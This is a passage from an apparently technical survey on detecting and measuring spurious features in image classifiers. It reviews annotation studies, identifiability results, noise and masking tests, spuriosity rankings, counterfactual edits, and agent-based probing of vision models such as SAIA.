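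In this first study, the majority called 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. The researchers had chosen classes on which two networks were especially accurate or inaccurate. Singla and colleagues then repeated the procedure for the other 768 classes, where workers called 468 of 3,840 neurons spurious. The spurious share was 13.8% in the first study and 12.2% in the second, so the choice of classes seems to have made little difference. Together, the studies found 630 spurious features in 357 classes.

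Neuhaus and colleagues relied on far fewer people. One machine learning researcher looked at ten components per class from neural PCA, which combines neurons into directions along which a class's images vary. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and removed the ones they disagreed with, leaving 322 in 233 classes. Because the second person looked only at the 337, the check could not recover any spurious features that the first person had missed.

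| | Singla and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items judged | 5,000 (five neurons per class) | 10,000 (ten components per class) |
| Judges | Five paid workers per neuron | One researcher, with a second checking the features marked spurious |
| What makes an item spurious | Most workers place the highlighted region outside the object | The synthesised image, the training images and the heatmaps all point to something outside the object |
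| Marked spurious | 630 (12.6%) | 322 (3.2%) |
| Classes affected | 357 | 233 |

The first study's criteria are looser because it looked for any feature outside the object, while Neuhaus and colleagues looked for harmful ones. If a neuron responds to water behind a duck, the first study needs only a heatmap that marks the water. The second also requires an image synthesised from plain grey to show mainly water, so a component could fail if its image also contained duck shapes. The studies also used different networks, and several neurons can respond to the same visible thing, so the criteria probably explain only part of the difference between the totals. Neither total is an estimate of how many spurious features ImageNet contains.

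Singla and colleagues also checked whether each neuron kept responding to the same thing across more images. For each neuron, they took the class's 260 most activating images and showed workers 15 of them. For 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, most workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing. The spurious labels are therefore less reliable when researchers apply them to hundreds of images. The check did not test whether the workers were right about what belongs to the object.

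### The limbs problem

In their first wording of the question, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then called limbs spurious for the class "dog", because a dog is still recognisable without them. The definition failed because it made every unnecessary feature spurious, and hardly any single part of an object is necessary for recognising it.

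The researchers changed the wording so that a feature is core if it is part of the object's definition and spurious otherwise. Under this wording, limbs are a core feature of a dog.

They also give a formal version, in which L is the label, C the core features and S the spurious ones:

P(L | C, S) = P(L | C)

Once the core features are known, the spurious ones provide no further information about the label. If a picture clearly shows a hummingbird's bill and feathers, a feeder doesn't make "hummingbird" any more likely. But if C contains a dog's head and coat, the dog's legs add almost nothing either, so the formula would allow them in S. The formula describes a division into core and spurious features that someone has already made. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the definition is incomplete, but their reason is that it ignores other possible confounding factors.

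The questionnaire also included examples stating that graffiti is not part of a freight car, that legs are not part of a maillot, and that a flower is background for a bee. When workers judged those features for those classes, their votes partly reflected the instructions.

### Cases that remain hard

In another of the questionnaire's examples, a baseball pitch counts as background for a player. But a baseball player is a person who plays baseball, and a photograph shows this mainly through clothing, equipment and setting. Calling the pitch background is reasonable if the label refers to the person's body, but less so if it refers to what the person is doing. In *UNBOX*, a ResNet-50 associated the class more with outdoor sports in general than with anything specific to baseball, and confused it with classes such as soccer. A model that used more detail from the pitch might make fewer such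 mistakes.

Singla and colleagues classify the flame of a matchstick as a spurious but useful feature. A bright flame can hide the match, and is then good evidence that a match is there. One could also argue that the flame is part of a burning match, which would make it a core feature that appears in only some pictures of the class.

Workers called all five top neurons spurious for 15 of the 1,000 classes, including "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". Their answer makes sense for "space bar", because the other keys aren't part of the space bar. But nearly every keyboard has a space bar, so a model that uses the other keys as evidence will usually be right. ImageNet also has a separate class for computer keyboards, and many photographs could reasonably have either label.

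A core feature can also trigger a prediction when the object is absent. *UNBOX* reports that the class "horizontal bar", a piece of gymnastics equipment, often responded to straight lines, such as the edge of an unrelated object. Straightness is a core feature of a horizontal bar, but many other things are straight too. A false detection therefore isn't enough to show that a feature is spurious.

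### Dependence on the list of labels

Flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus all have their own classes in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. A feeder is not part of a hummingbird under either list of labels, but in the larger list it is a core feature of its own class, and a picture of a feeder with no bird has a correct label. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that such features should then no longer be spurious for the original classes, since a model has a reason to learn the difference between a hummingbird and a feeder. They found that models trained on the larger list relied on these features less but still used them.

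The standard list also contains pairs of classes with the same or nearly the same meaning. Neuhaus and colleagues mention "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "notebook" and "laptop", and two classes called "maillot". When two labels mean the same thing, no part of the object distinguishes them. A model that still chooses correctly between them must be using something incidental, such as the way people photographed each set. The problem is in the labels, so asking whether that feature is part of the object can't fix it. The researchers set these pairs aside as flaws in the dataset.

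### What data can identify without a judge

Even a large dataset may not be enough to separate core features from spurious ones unless someone interprets the label. One approach that tries to avoid this is to look for features whose relationship to the label stays the same across different settings, such as photographs from different places.

Suppose that 95% of garden photographs containing a long bill show a hummingbird, and so do 95% of those containing a feeder. The garden photographs alone give no reason to prefer the bill to the feeder as a feature. In photographs from a forest where other birds also use the feeders, the figure is still 95% for bills but falls to 20% for feeders. The forest photographs show that the feeder is the unreliable feature, which more garden photographs could not have shown.

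Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work this out for a simplified case with linear relationships and normally distributed data. Some features have a stable relationship with the label Y in every setting. The others follow the label to a degree that depends on the setting e:

spurious features in setting e = μₑY + noise

Here μₑ is a list of numbers, one for each spurious feature, giving the strength of its relationship with the label. If μₑ is the same in every setting, no amount of data can identify the stable features. To state how much the settings must differ, the researchers combine the differences between all pairs of settings in a matrix:

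F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ

A full-rank F is enough to identify the stable features, except in some special cases. F has full rank when the relationship with the label differs between at least two settings for every spurious feature and every weighted combination of them. With m independent spurious features, this requires at least m + 1 settings.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The paper's standard synthetic experiments used four stable features, 16 spurious ones and only four settings. The share of stable features identified correctly was 20% when the settings differed very little, the same as picking four of the 20 features at random, and rose to 100% when they differed more. Under further assumptions, the number of examples needed per setting is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the settings differ. Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of examples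 needed, so a few very different settings can be more useful than many similar ones.

Finding the stable features can also take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume, there are cases where an exhaustive search would succeed with a manageable amount of data but no fast method would. These are worst cases, and real datasets may be easier.

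The results on real images are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, an ordinary classifier's worst-group accuracy rose from 68% on the "low diversity" version to 84% on the "high diversity" version. But the researchers made the second version by removing a strong correlation between bird and background that all the settings had shared. A weaker correlation would help a classifier even if the settings were no more varied.

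ImageNet doesn't record which setting each picture came from, so someone would have to divide the pictures into settings first. Even then, the method identifies stable features, which may not be parts of the object. If black swans appeared on water in every setting, the method would identify water as a stable feature.

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, propose a measure of how spurious a dataset is. They divide the information that the core features F and the spurious features B provide about the label Y into four parts:

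total information = unique to B + unique to F + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either set of features alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. The measure is the information unique to B, which is zero when the core features also contain everything B reveals about the label. In Waterbirds, the background had far more unique information than the bird, which helps explain why classifiers use the background.

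This measure also requires someone to decide what belongs to the object. The researchers put the bird in F and the background in B. If they had swapped the two, the same calculation would have measured the "spuriousness" of the bird. The measure also describes the dataset rather than which features a model relies on. If bird and background both predicted the label perfectly, all the information would be redundant and the measure would be zero, yet a model might still use only the background. Murali and colleagues' classifier similarly relied on handwritten digits and ignored equally informative pictures of clothing.

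### Features outside the object can still help

Even if a feature is not part of the object, removing it may not improve the model. Khani and Liang (2020) show why with a small example in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. The correct answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, so it contains no information that the core features lack. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2.

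Many sets of weights fit this example, and the training method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, it gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Both models are then tested on a new case with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1, where the correct answer is 4.

| Model | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
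| Without s | 2 | 2 |
| With s, if α = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 |
| With s, if α = −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 4 |

The training data contained no information about z₂. Using s amounts to guessing that z₂ has a weight of α, which may be better or worse than guessing zero. Here, removing s makes the predictions worse whenever α is between 0 and 4.

Khani and Liang found a similar pattern in CelebA portraits. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 pictures to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with and without a separate input for whether the person wore earrings.

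| Group | Share of portraits | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the input lowered overall accuracy by one point, raising it for people who didn't fit the correlation and lowering it for those who did. Whether this is an improvement depends on which errors matter more, and we can't decide that from the fact that earrings are not lipstick. Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. When the researchers removed an input for hair colour but kept the one for earrings, accuracy for people with only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

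These results have limited bearing on large image classifiers, because the earrings were still visible in the photographs after the researchers removed the input, and the training set was tiny. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. In ImageNet, removing a spurious feature may reduce accuracy for a simpler reason. Neuhaus and colleagues note that cropping often cuts the object out of test pictures labelled "balance beam" or "puck", leaving only the surroundings as evidence.

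### Automating the judgment

Researchers have started to use language models in place of human judges. In SpurLens, Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4 remove suggestions that were part of the object, such as "screen" for "laptop". The people who checked SpurLens judged only the detector's output, so they did not test whether GPT-4 was right to treat a screen as part of a laptop.

In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025), people write down what the classifier should look at for each class, and a vision-language model compares this with explanations of the classifier's predictions on individual images. People still make the central judgment, but once per class instead of once per feature. To save computing time, the method examines only the training images on which the classifier is most certain, assuming that spurious features are easier to learn and make the classifier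 more certain. A classifier may also be certain because the object is unusually clear, so some of these images may show no problem.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, left the judgment about each feature to a language model. They studied X-rays of collapsed lungs, with chest drains as the spurious feature. The training set had 576 X-rays showing both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 showing neither, so a classifier could label every training image correctly by detecting the drain.

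1. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of an existing X-ray model, which gave 12,288 features.
2. They kept the 120 features that best distinguished the two groups of X-rays.
3. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic that can also read images, described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10, with 10 being the most spurious. It saw no labels for drains.
4. They used the features with a score of at least 8 to estimate which X-rays contained something spurious, and from this worked out the directions in the model's activity that carried the spurious information.
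5. They trained a new classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions.

The researchers tried two prompts. The first was for features that marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 features scored at least 8. The second was more general, for features that marked something that wasn't itself evidence of a collapsed lung, and 38 scored at least 8. With both prompts, the researchers found the same feature for a drain crossing the chest. With the general prompt, they also found features for heart monitor leads, text printed along the top of the image, and black padding at its edge.

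An ordinary classifier was right for only 33.3% of its worst group, compared with 56.0% for one trained on data in which drains and collapsed lungs were unrelated. Classifiers trained with the language model's scores matched or exceeded 56.0% in several versions of the method, and the two prompts worked about equally well. For both prompts, the directions derived from the scores had an overlap of 0.98 out of 1 with the direction the researchers calculated from real drain labels.

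This is encouraging evidence that a language model can recognise a spurious feature without being told what to look for. But the evidence is indirect, because Fel and colleagues judged the scores mainly by how well the resulting classifiers performed rather than by whether radiologists agreed with them. The method combines dozens of features, so a few wrong scores might have made little difference to performance. Each group in the test set also had only 25 patients, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

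The procedure also used drain labels in two other places. The researchers derived the directions from 600 X-rays, chosen so that half the patients with a collapsed lung had drains, as did half of those without. They also chose the method's settings by its accuracy on the worst group, which they could calculate only because they knew which patients had drains. Someone looking for an unknown spurious feature would have neither advantage. Chest drains are also a well-known problem in this field, so Claude may have already known about them. Finding the heart monitor leads and printed text comes closer to testing whether the method can find something unexpected, but the researchers didn't separately measure how much the classifier relied on them.

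## Removing or varying the feature in real images

Testing whether a classifier relies on a spurious feature, such as a bird feeder in hummingbird images, requires either changing the feature in an image or comparing images in which it already differs. People can agree that a feeder isn't part of a hummingbird without knowing whether the classifier relies on it.

### Adding noise to a region

Singla and Feizi damaged the part of the image that contained a feature and measured how far accuracy fell. They used each neuron's heatmap as a soft mask m, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and added random noise in proportion to it:

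damaged image = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the original image, z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, σ sets the strength of the noise, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. With σ = 0.25, the value used in most tests, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 where the mask is 1 and 0.05 where it is 0.2. The image's contents remain recognisable.

Blacking out the region would remove more of the feature, but ImageNet classifiers aren't trained on pictures with blacked-out areas, so the black area itself could lower their accuracy. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet pictures, and a ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions, even when they started with the least important squares. With half of each picture missing, it often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because of the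 pattern of squares. Noise has another advantage when a mask is inaccurate, because any part of the object that the mask covers by mistake stays partly visible.

The workers had labelled each feature from only five images, but the noise test used the 65 images, out of the class's training images, on which the neuron's value was highest. To check that the labels applied to this larger set, Singla and Feizi showed five workers the heatmaps for the top five and bottom five of the 65 images. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said both sets highlighted the same thing.

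In one of the most striking results, a standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the images in the class "drake", but noise on the two spurious features, which included water, lowered accuracy by 41.5 and 46.1 points. Noise on the three core features, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Each feature was tested on 65 images, so a drop of 41.5 points is 27 images and a drop of 4.6 points is three. Noise on fingers lowered accuracy for "band aid" by 41.5 points, and noise on food lowered accuracy for "plate" by 32.3 points.

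Of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, 34 had one where adding noise lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than adding noise to some core feature of the same class. This count may overstate the problem, because a class qualifies even if only its least important core feature falls that far behind. For example, a bird class would qualify if noise on the water lowered accuracy by 25 points, noise on the tail by 2 and noise on the head by 60, even though the model depends mainly on the head.

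Singla and Feizi also compared average drops in accuracy across four networks: ResNet-50, a wider version of it, and two sizes of EfficientNet. In all four, noise on spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much as noise on core regions, at every strength they tried. They concluded that the networks did not distinguish between the two kinds of region. The effect of noise varied far more between classes. ResNet-50 correctly classified every noise-free picture of a triumphal arch and of an ostrich, but very strong noise on the spurious regions (σ = 2) reduced its accuracy to about 40% for arches and almost zero for ostriches.

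### Masks that cover the wrong region

These results depend on the masks. If a mask meant for the background also covers much of the object, accuracy may fall because the noise has damaged the object.

 

Singla and colleagues identified this overlap and two other faults. The original test damaged core and spurious regions in different sets of images, and the spurious masks were less reliable than the core ones. In their revised test, they used only images with a core mask, enlarged that mask to cover more of the object, and treated everything outside it as the other region. They also introduced a score, relative core sensitivity, to allow for the fact that some models tolerate noise better than others:

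relative core sensitivity = (A − B) / (2 × the smaller of ā and 1 − ā)

A is the accuracy with noise outside the object, B is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. For example, a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained had an accuracy of 74.4% on images without added noise, 52.0% with noise outside the object and 12.1% with noise on it. The average of the last two is about 32%, so the largest possible gap was about 64 points. The actual gap was about 40 points, which gives a score of about 0.62.

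This network clearly depended more on the object than on its surroundings, which the original test had not found for its four networks. Across 42 models, the average score was 0.41 for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and 0.23 for transformers, so the transformers appeared to rely more on the surroundings than the convolutional networks did. The revised comparison is fairer, but it no longer tests any particular candidate feature, because noise on everything outside a hummingbird damages the feeder, the leaves and the sky together.

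*Spuriosity Rankings* damages individual features, leaving out any part that overlaps the core mask. It turns the region grey to remove colour, blurs it to remove texture, or cuts it into patches and rotates them to disrupt shape. In one image of a bookcase, rotating patches of the books changed the prediction to "tobacco shop". Across all 5,000 pairs of classes and features, the drops in accuracy for a ResNet-50 and a small transformer had a correlation of 0.72, which suggests that the two networks used similar information.

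### Altered images are unlike the training data

Noise reduces the problem that Jain and colleagues found with black squares but doesn't remove it. *Spuriosity Rankings* reports that the noise test's results depended too much on the strength of the noise. Some models are also trained on noisy images, so a small drop in performance may reflect only that training.

Transformers allow cleaner removal because they represent each image patch as a separate token, which researchers can delete without putting anything in its place. When Jain and colleagues deleted tokens from a small vision transformer, it usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing. This method doesn't work for convolutional networks, which need a complete grid of pixels. Retraining one, a ResNet-50, on images with missing squares made its predictions much more stable, but the retrained network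 may not rely on the same features as the original.

Hosseini and colleagues used token dropping to remove the object instead of the spurious feature. They deleted every token that overlapped the object, then asked three vision-language models whether the object was there. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, which are all wrong if the deletion was complete.

| Model | HardImageNet, with feature | HardImageNet, without | COCO, with feature | COCO, without |
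|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.2 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.2 | 31.5 | 20.4 | 34.8 | 15.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 45.7 | 34.6 | 40.0 | 16.4 |

Qwen2-VL reported the missing object in half of the HardImageNet pictures that showed the spurious feature, but also in 37.2% of those without it. On COCO, its rate without the feature was 15.1% in the altered pictures, compared with 1.8% in unaltered pictures that lacked the object. Hosseini and colleagues think the rates are high because the altered pictures are unlike the models' training data. The models may also rely on other parts of the object's surroundings, which are still in the pictures. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

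The difference of 13 points is better evidence of reliance than the 50.2%, because the researchers dropped tokens from both groups of pictures. Filling the object's outline with black instead produced a similar difference of 17.4 points for Qwen2-VL, but it leaves a silhouette. In one picture of a howler monkey, Qwen2-VL detected the silhouette of an animal floating in the air, but it detected nothing wrong after token dropping.

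### Comparing images without altering them

*Spuriosity Rankings* avoids altered images by comparing real photographs of the same class. It gives each photograph a score based on the neurons that people had labelled spurious for the class:

spuriosity = average of (neuron's value − class mean) / class standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation puts the neurons on the same scale, so one with large values doesn't dominate. The researchers compared accuracy on the ten top-ranked and ten bottom-ranked validation images of each class, for 89 models and the 357 classes with a spurious feature. Every model did worse on the images with the weakest spurious features, by between 10 and 30 points on average.

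In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was the reverse of the average, and models did worse when the spurious feature was strong. One was "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the top-ranked images. These images show much of the car, and ImageNet has several classes for cars, so a model may name the car instead of the wheel. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the top-ranked images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the bottom-ranked ones. Many of the apparent errors may therefore be reasonable answers for ambiguous images.

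The ranking and the noise test give conflicting results for zero-shot CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. Its transformer versions had the lowest relative core sensitivity of the models that Singla and colleagues tested. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, however, zero-shot CLIP did better on the bottom-ranked images than its accuracy on the top-ranked ones predicted. CLIP may respond differently to noise. It may also rely on features that the ranking doesn't measure, since the ranking uses neurons from a network trained on ImageNet. Consistent with this, CLIP's accuracy gaps between top- and bottom-ranked images matched those of other models least well. Both tests indicate that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features.

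### Object size as a rival explanation

Photographs that differ in one feature usually differ in others too. For example, people can get close to a hummingbird at a feeder, so the bird may look larger in photographs with a feeder than in those without one.

Object size has a large effect on accuracy. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto the centre of random backgrounds 224 pixels wide. A ResNet-50 recognised 8.7% of the objects when they were 56 pixels wide, 28.4% at 84 pixels and 46.6% at 112 pixels. Pasted images are artificial, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary photographs, but an effect this large could easily produce a gap between the two ends of a ranking.

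The invented example below has two models and 200 photographs of hummingbirds. Half of the photographs show a feeder.

| Photographs | Number | Recognised by Model C | Recognised by Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder, large bird | 80 | 76 (95%) | 76 (95%) |
| Feeder, small bird | 20 | 12 (60%) | 15 (75%) |
| No feeder, large bird | 40 | 38 (95%) | 36 (90%) |
| No feeder, small bird | 60 | 36 (60%) | 30 (50%) |

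Model C recognises 88% of the birds at feeders and 74% of the others. This 14-point gap arises entirely because large birds make up a greater share of the birds at feeders. The model's accuracy is 95% on large birds and 60% on small ones, with or without a feeder.

Model D has a gap of 25 points, from 91% to 66%. The gap is 5 points among large birds and 25 among small ones. Since 60% of all the photographs show large birds and 40% small ones, the gap adjusted for size is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 13 points. About half of the original gap was due to size.

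ImageNet provides boxes around the objects in all its validation images, so researchers could make this comparison without new labels. But ten images at each end are too few to divide a single class by size, so researchers would have to pool classes or use more images. Images matched for object size could still differ in other ways, such as blur, lighting and pose.

These differences can hide a model's reliance on a feature as well as exaggerate it. A picture with a lot of water may have less room for the duck, which would lower accuracy on the top-ranked images. *Spuriosity Rankings* notes that lighters are much easier to see in its low-ranked images than in its high-ranked images, which show a flame in the dark. A small accuracy gap for "lighter" would therefore be weak evidence that a model ignores the flame.

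Retraining gives some further evidence, though it is inconclusive. *Spuriosity Rankings* retrained the final layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each class. This reduced the average gap to below 5 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random images did not close the gap. The models may have learned to rely less on spurious features, or they may have become better at recognising objects that are small or awkwardly placed.

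SpurLens keeps the largest of many gaps, so chance also inflates its results. To estimate this effect, Hosseini and colleagues put the images in random order 16 times, kept the largest gap, and averaged it over repeated runs. For Qwen2-VL on COCO, random orders gave a gap of 8.7 points, compared with 15.2 for SpurLens. On HardImageNet, they gave 5.3 points, compared with 5.9 for SpurLens, so nearly all of the SpurLens gap there could be due to chance. *Spuriosity Rankings* is less exposed to this problem because people chose the spurious features before anyone measured the gaps.

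### Masking regions and suppressing features in fixed models

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues tested both masking and changes inside the network, without retraining the models under study. They used CelebA, Waterbirds, Camelyon17, chest X-rays from CheXpert and skin photographs from ISIC2019. In each training set, they made a known feature, such as gender or the source of the picture, correlate strongly with the label.

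To locate the regions tied to that feature, they compared heatmaps from three networks:

- the network under study
- a reference network trained to predict the same label from data with little or no correlation
- a network trained to predict the spurious feature itself

A region counted as spurious if the heatmaps of the network under study and the feature network agreed there in a way the reference network didn't explain. It counted as a task region if the network under study agreed with the reference network in a way the feature network didn't explain. The researchers then grouped images with similar patterns and averaged the maps within each group.

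The masking test divided each image into 256 squares and covered 32 of them. The internal test multiplied the network's activity at each location by (1 − s)(1 + t), where s is how strongly the location is tied to the spurious feature and t is how strongly it is tied to the task, both on a scale from 0 to 1. This multiplies the activity by 0 at a purely spurious location and by 2 at a pure task location.

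The table gives the results for ResNet-50, in percentage points. The accuracy gap is the difference between the best and worst of the four combinations of label and feature, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Dataset | Accuracy, spurious regions masked | Accuracy, task regions masked | Accuracy, random regions masked | Gap, spurious regions masked | Gap, activity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
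| CelebA | −0.7 | −10.5 | −2.4 | +1.2 | −7.7 |
| CheXpert | +0.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 | −5.9 | −0.1 |
| Waterbirds | +1.3 | −26.5 | −8.7 | +1.7 | −5.4 |
| Camelyon17 | −4.1 | −6.2 | −5.9 | +9.7 | −3.5 |
| ISIC2019 | −0.3 | −2.5 | −3.6 | +2.2 | −1.0 |

Masking the spurious regions hardly changed accuracy on most datasets, but the networks may still have used them. The test sets contained equal numbers of each combination of class and spurious feature, so half of the images broke the correlation. Removing a spurious feature should raise accuracy on those images and lower it on the rest, and the two effects can cancel out. The accuracy gap is more informative, and masking reduced it only on CheXpert. On Waterbirds, covering an eighth of the picture leaves most of the background visible. On Camelyon17, the colour that identifies the hospital is spread across the whole image. Achara and colleagues call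 the masking tests inconclusive, partly because masked images differ from the training data.

Changing the activity inside the network reduced the gap on all five datasets, though by very little on CheXpert and ISIC2019. The transformers improved more, and after five rounds of changes their gap had fallen by 20.3 points on CheXpert, 17.7 on Waterbirds and 6.5 to 9.8 on the others, with little or no loss of accuracy.

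These reductions are only indirect evidence of reliance, because the method strengthens task regions as well as suppressing spurious ones. Suppression alone did not reliably reduce the gap on Camelyon17 or ISIC2019. Suppressing a region is also less specific than suppressing one sparse feature, since it scales everything the network represents at that location. Achara and colleagues also acknowledge that two networks can agree about a region because both give it less importance than expected. Some regions that the maps mark as spurious may therefore be ones that the network hardly used.

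## Testing hypotheses with edited and generated images

An edit can remove the feeder from a photograph of a hummingbird and leave everything else unchanged, including the size of the bird. If the classifier then stops predicting "hummingbird", the feeder must have mattered for that picture. Researchers call the edited copy a counterfactual image. Comparing it with the original is closer to an experiment than comparing different photographs, and it can still look like an ordinary photograph, unlike a picture with added noise or a black mask.

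### Pasting in a coloured patch

The simplest edit adds the suspected feature to pictures that lack it. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) did this with images of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. One collection there consists of benign lesions photographed with coloured patches, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion.

The researchers had trained a vision-language model on unlabelled nature photographs to describe what distinguishes one image from others. For the skin images, it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although nobody had given it any information about the patches. A linear classifier then used how well each image matched a set of such phrases to predict whether the lesion was malignant.

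Xiang and colleagues inserted a patch into each malignant test image that the classifier had classified correctly. The classifier then misclassified 74.9% of the edited images. The researchers removed 6,463 training images that the phrases had flagged as containing a patch, retrained the classifier and repeated the test. The error rate fell to 59.9%.

The lesions were the same before and after the edit, so inserting the patch caused the errors. This is strong evidence that the classifier was sensitive to the patch, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the link between patches and benign lesions. The researchers report no control with a neutral object, such as a grey disc of the same size. Almost any change might cause errors on some images that the classifier had only just got right. If a grey disc had caused errors in 30% of the images (an invented figure), only about 45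 of the 74.9 percentage points would be specific to the coloured patch.

The fall to 59.9% is also hard to interpret. Each classifier was tested only on images it had classified correctly, so the two rates may cover different images. About 95% of the removed images came from the benign collection, and a classifier trained on fewer benign examples may classify more lesions as malignant whether or not they have a patch. The remaining error rate is high, perhaps because the filter missed about one in six of the patched training images.

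### An agent that tests its own explanations

Inserting a patch requires someone to suspect the patch first. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated both the guessing and the testing. Their agent, SAIA, is a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) that writes and runs short programs. Given a vision model and a target such as "teddy bear", it can take six actions:

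- get the vision model's score for an image
- retrieve the real images that score highest
- generate new images from a text description
- edit an existing image, for example by changing the season
- get a written summary of what several images have in common
- display images and results in a notebook

It combines these actions in the following loop.

1. **Propose.** SAIA examines high-scoring images and lists hypotheses, such as that the model prefers teddy bears in educational settings.
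2. **Experiment.** It generates and edits images to test the hypotheses, and revises the list until it settles on one description.
3. **Self-test.** A separate language model turns the description into 20 prompts. Ten ask for the target with the suspected attribute, and ten ask for the target without it. An image generator draws the pictures and the vision model scores them.
4. **Stop or repeat.** If the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, SAIA reports its description. Otherwise, it studies the 20 pictures and their scores, along with ten high-scoring real images, and returns to the first step.

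SAIA runs for at most ten rounds, then reports the description that best matched the model's behaviour. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and a run of ten costs about $3. In the teddy bear example, pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA dropped its broader explanation about educational settings.

The self-test is weaker than comparing one picture before and after an edit, because the two sets show different teddy bears in different scenes. Both sets also contain the target, so the test measures how the attribute affects recognition, but not whether the attribute alone would cause a false detection.

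### 130 models with built-in reliance

Li and colleagues built 130 models that each rely on a chosen attribute, so that they could compare SAIA's descriptions with known answers. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute. For example, one bird detector gives its full score to a bird on a beach and a reduced score to a bird anywhere else. They tested a strong and a weaker reduction.

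The benchmark covers 18 kinds of reliance, including reliance on the object's colour or material, its setting, its state (such as an open umbrella), and the age or gender of the person using it. Some models reverse a familiar association. For example, one apron detector responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Not all of these attributes are spurious, since the colour of a red bus is part of the bus. SAIA looks for any kind of reliance, and the user decides whether it is a problem.

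The researchers compared SAIA with three simpler methods. The first described the highest-scoring images without running experiments. The second, based on an earlier agent called MAIA, ran experiments with SAIA's tools but had no self-test. The third ran the MAIA-style agent ten times and kept the best description.

One measure was how often a description correctly predicted whether a newly generated image would score high or low. SAIA improved over successive rounds and did better than all three alternatives. This measure favors SAIA because it closely resembles the self-test that SAIA tries to pass, although the ten-run method also used the measure to choose its answer. For a second measure, GPT-4 chose which of two descriptions was closer to the true one. When the built-in reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the alternative, which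 is a modest lead over the 50% that would mean no difference.

SAIA did worse on models for which either of two attributes was enough than on models that required both. It found both attributes in four of the five models that required both for a full score, while the MAIA-style agent never did. In the five models for which either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in one case and neither in three. For a detector that preferred wooden benches or benches on a beach, it reported "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

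This weakness could matter for ordinary classifiers too. If either a bill or a feeder is enough for a classifier to predict "hummingbird", removing one may not change the prediction while the other remains.

### Teachers in classrooms and pedestrians at crossings

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and on the autonomous-driving version of YOLOv8, a 2023 object detector. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. For YOLOv8, it reported a reliance on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and a preference for bikers seen from behind or at 45 degrees.

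The researchers then selected real photographs with and without each attribute. The table gives the average scores. CLIP's scores measure how well the picture matches a phrase such as "a picture of a scientist", and YOLOv8's are detection scores.

| Model and target | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
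| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
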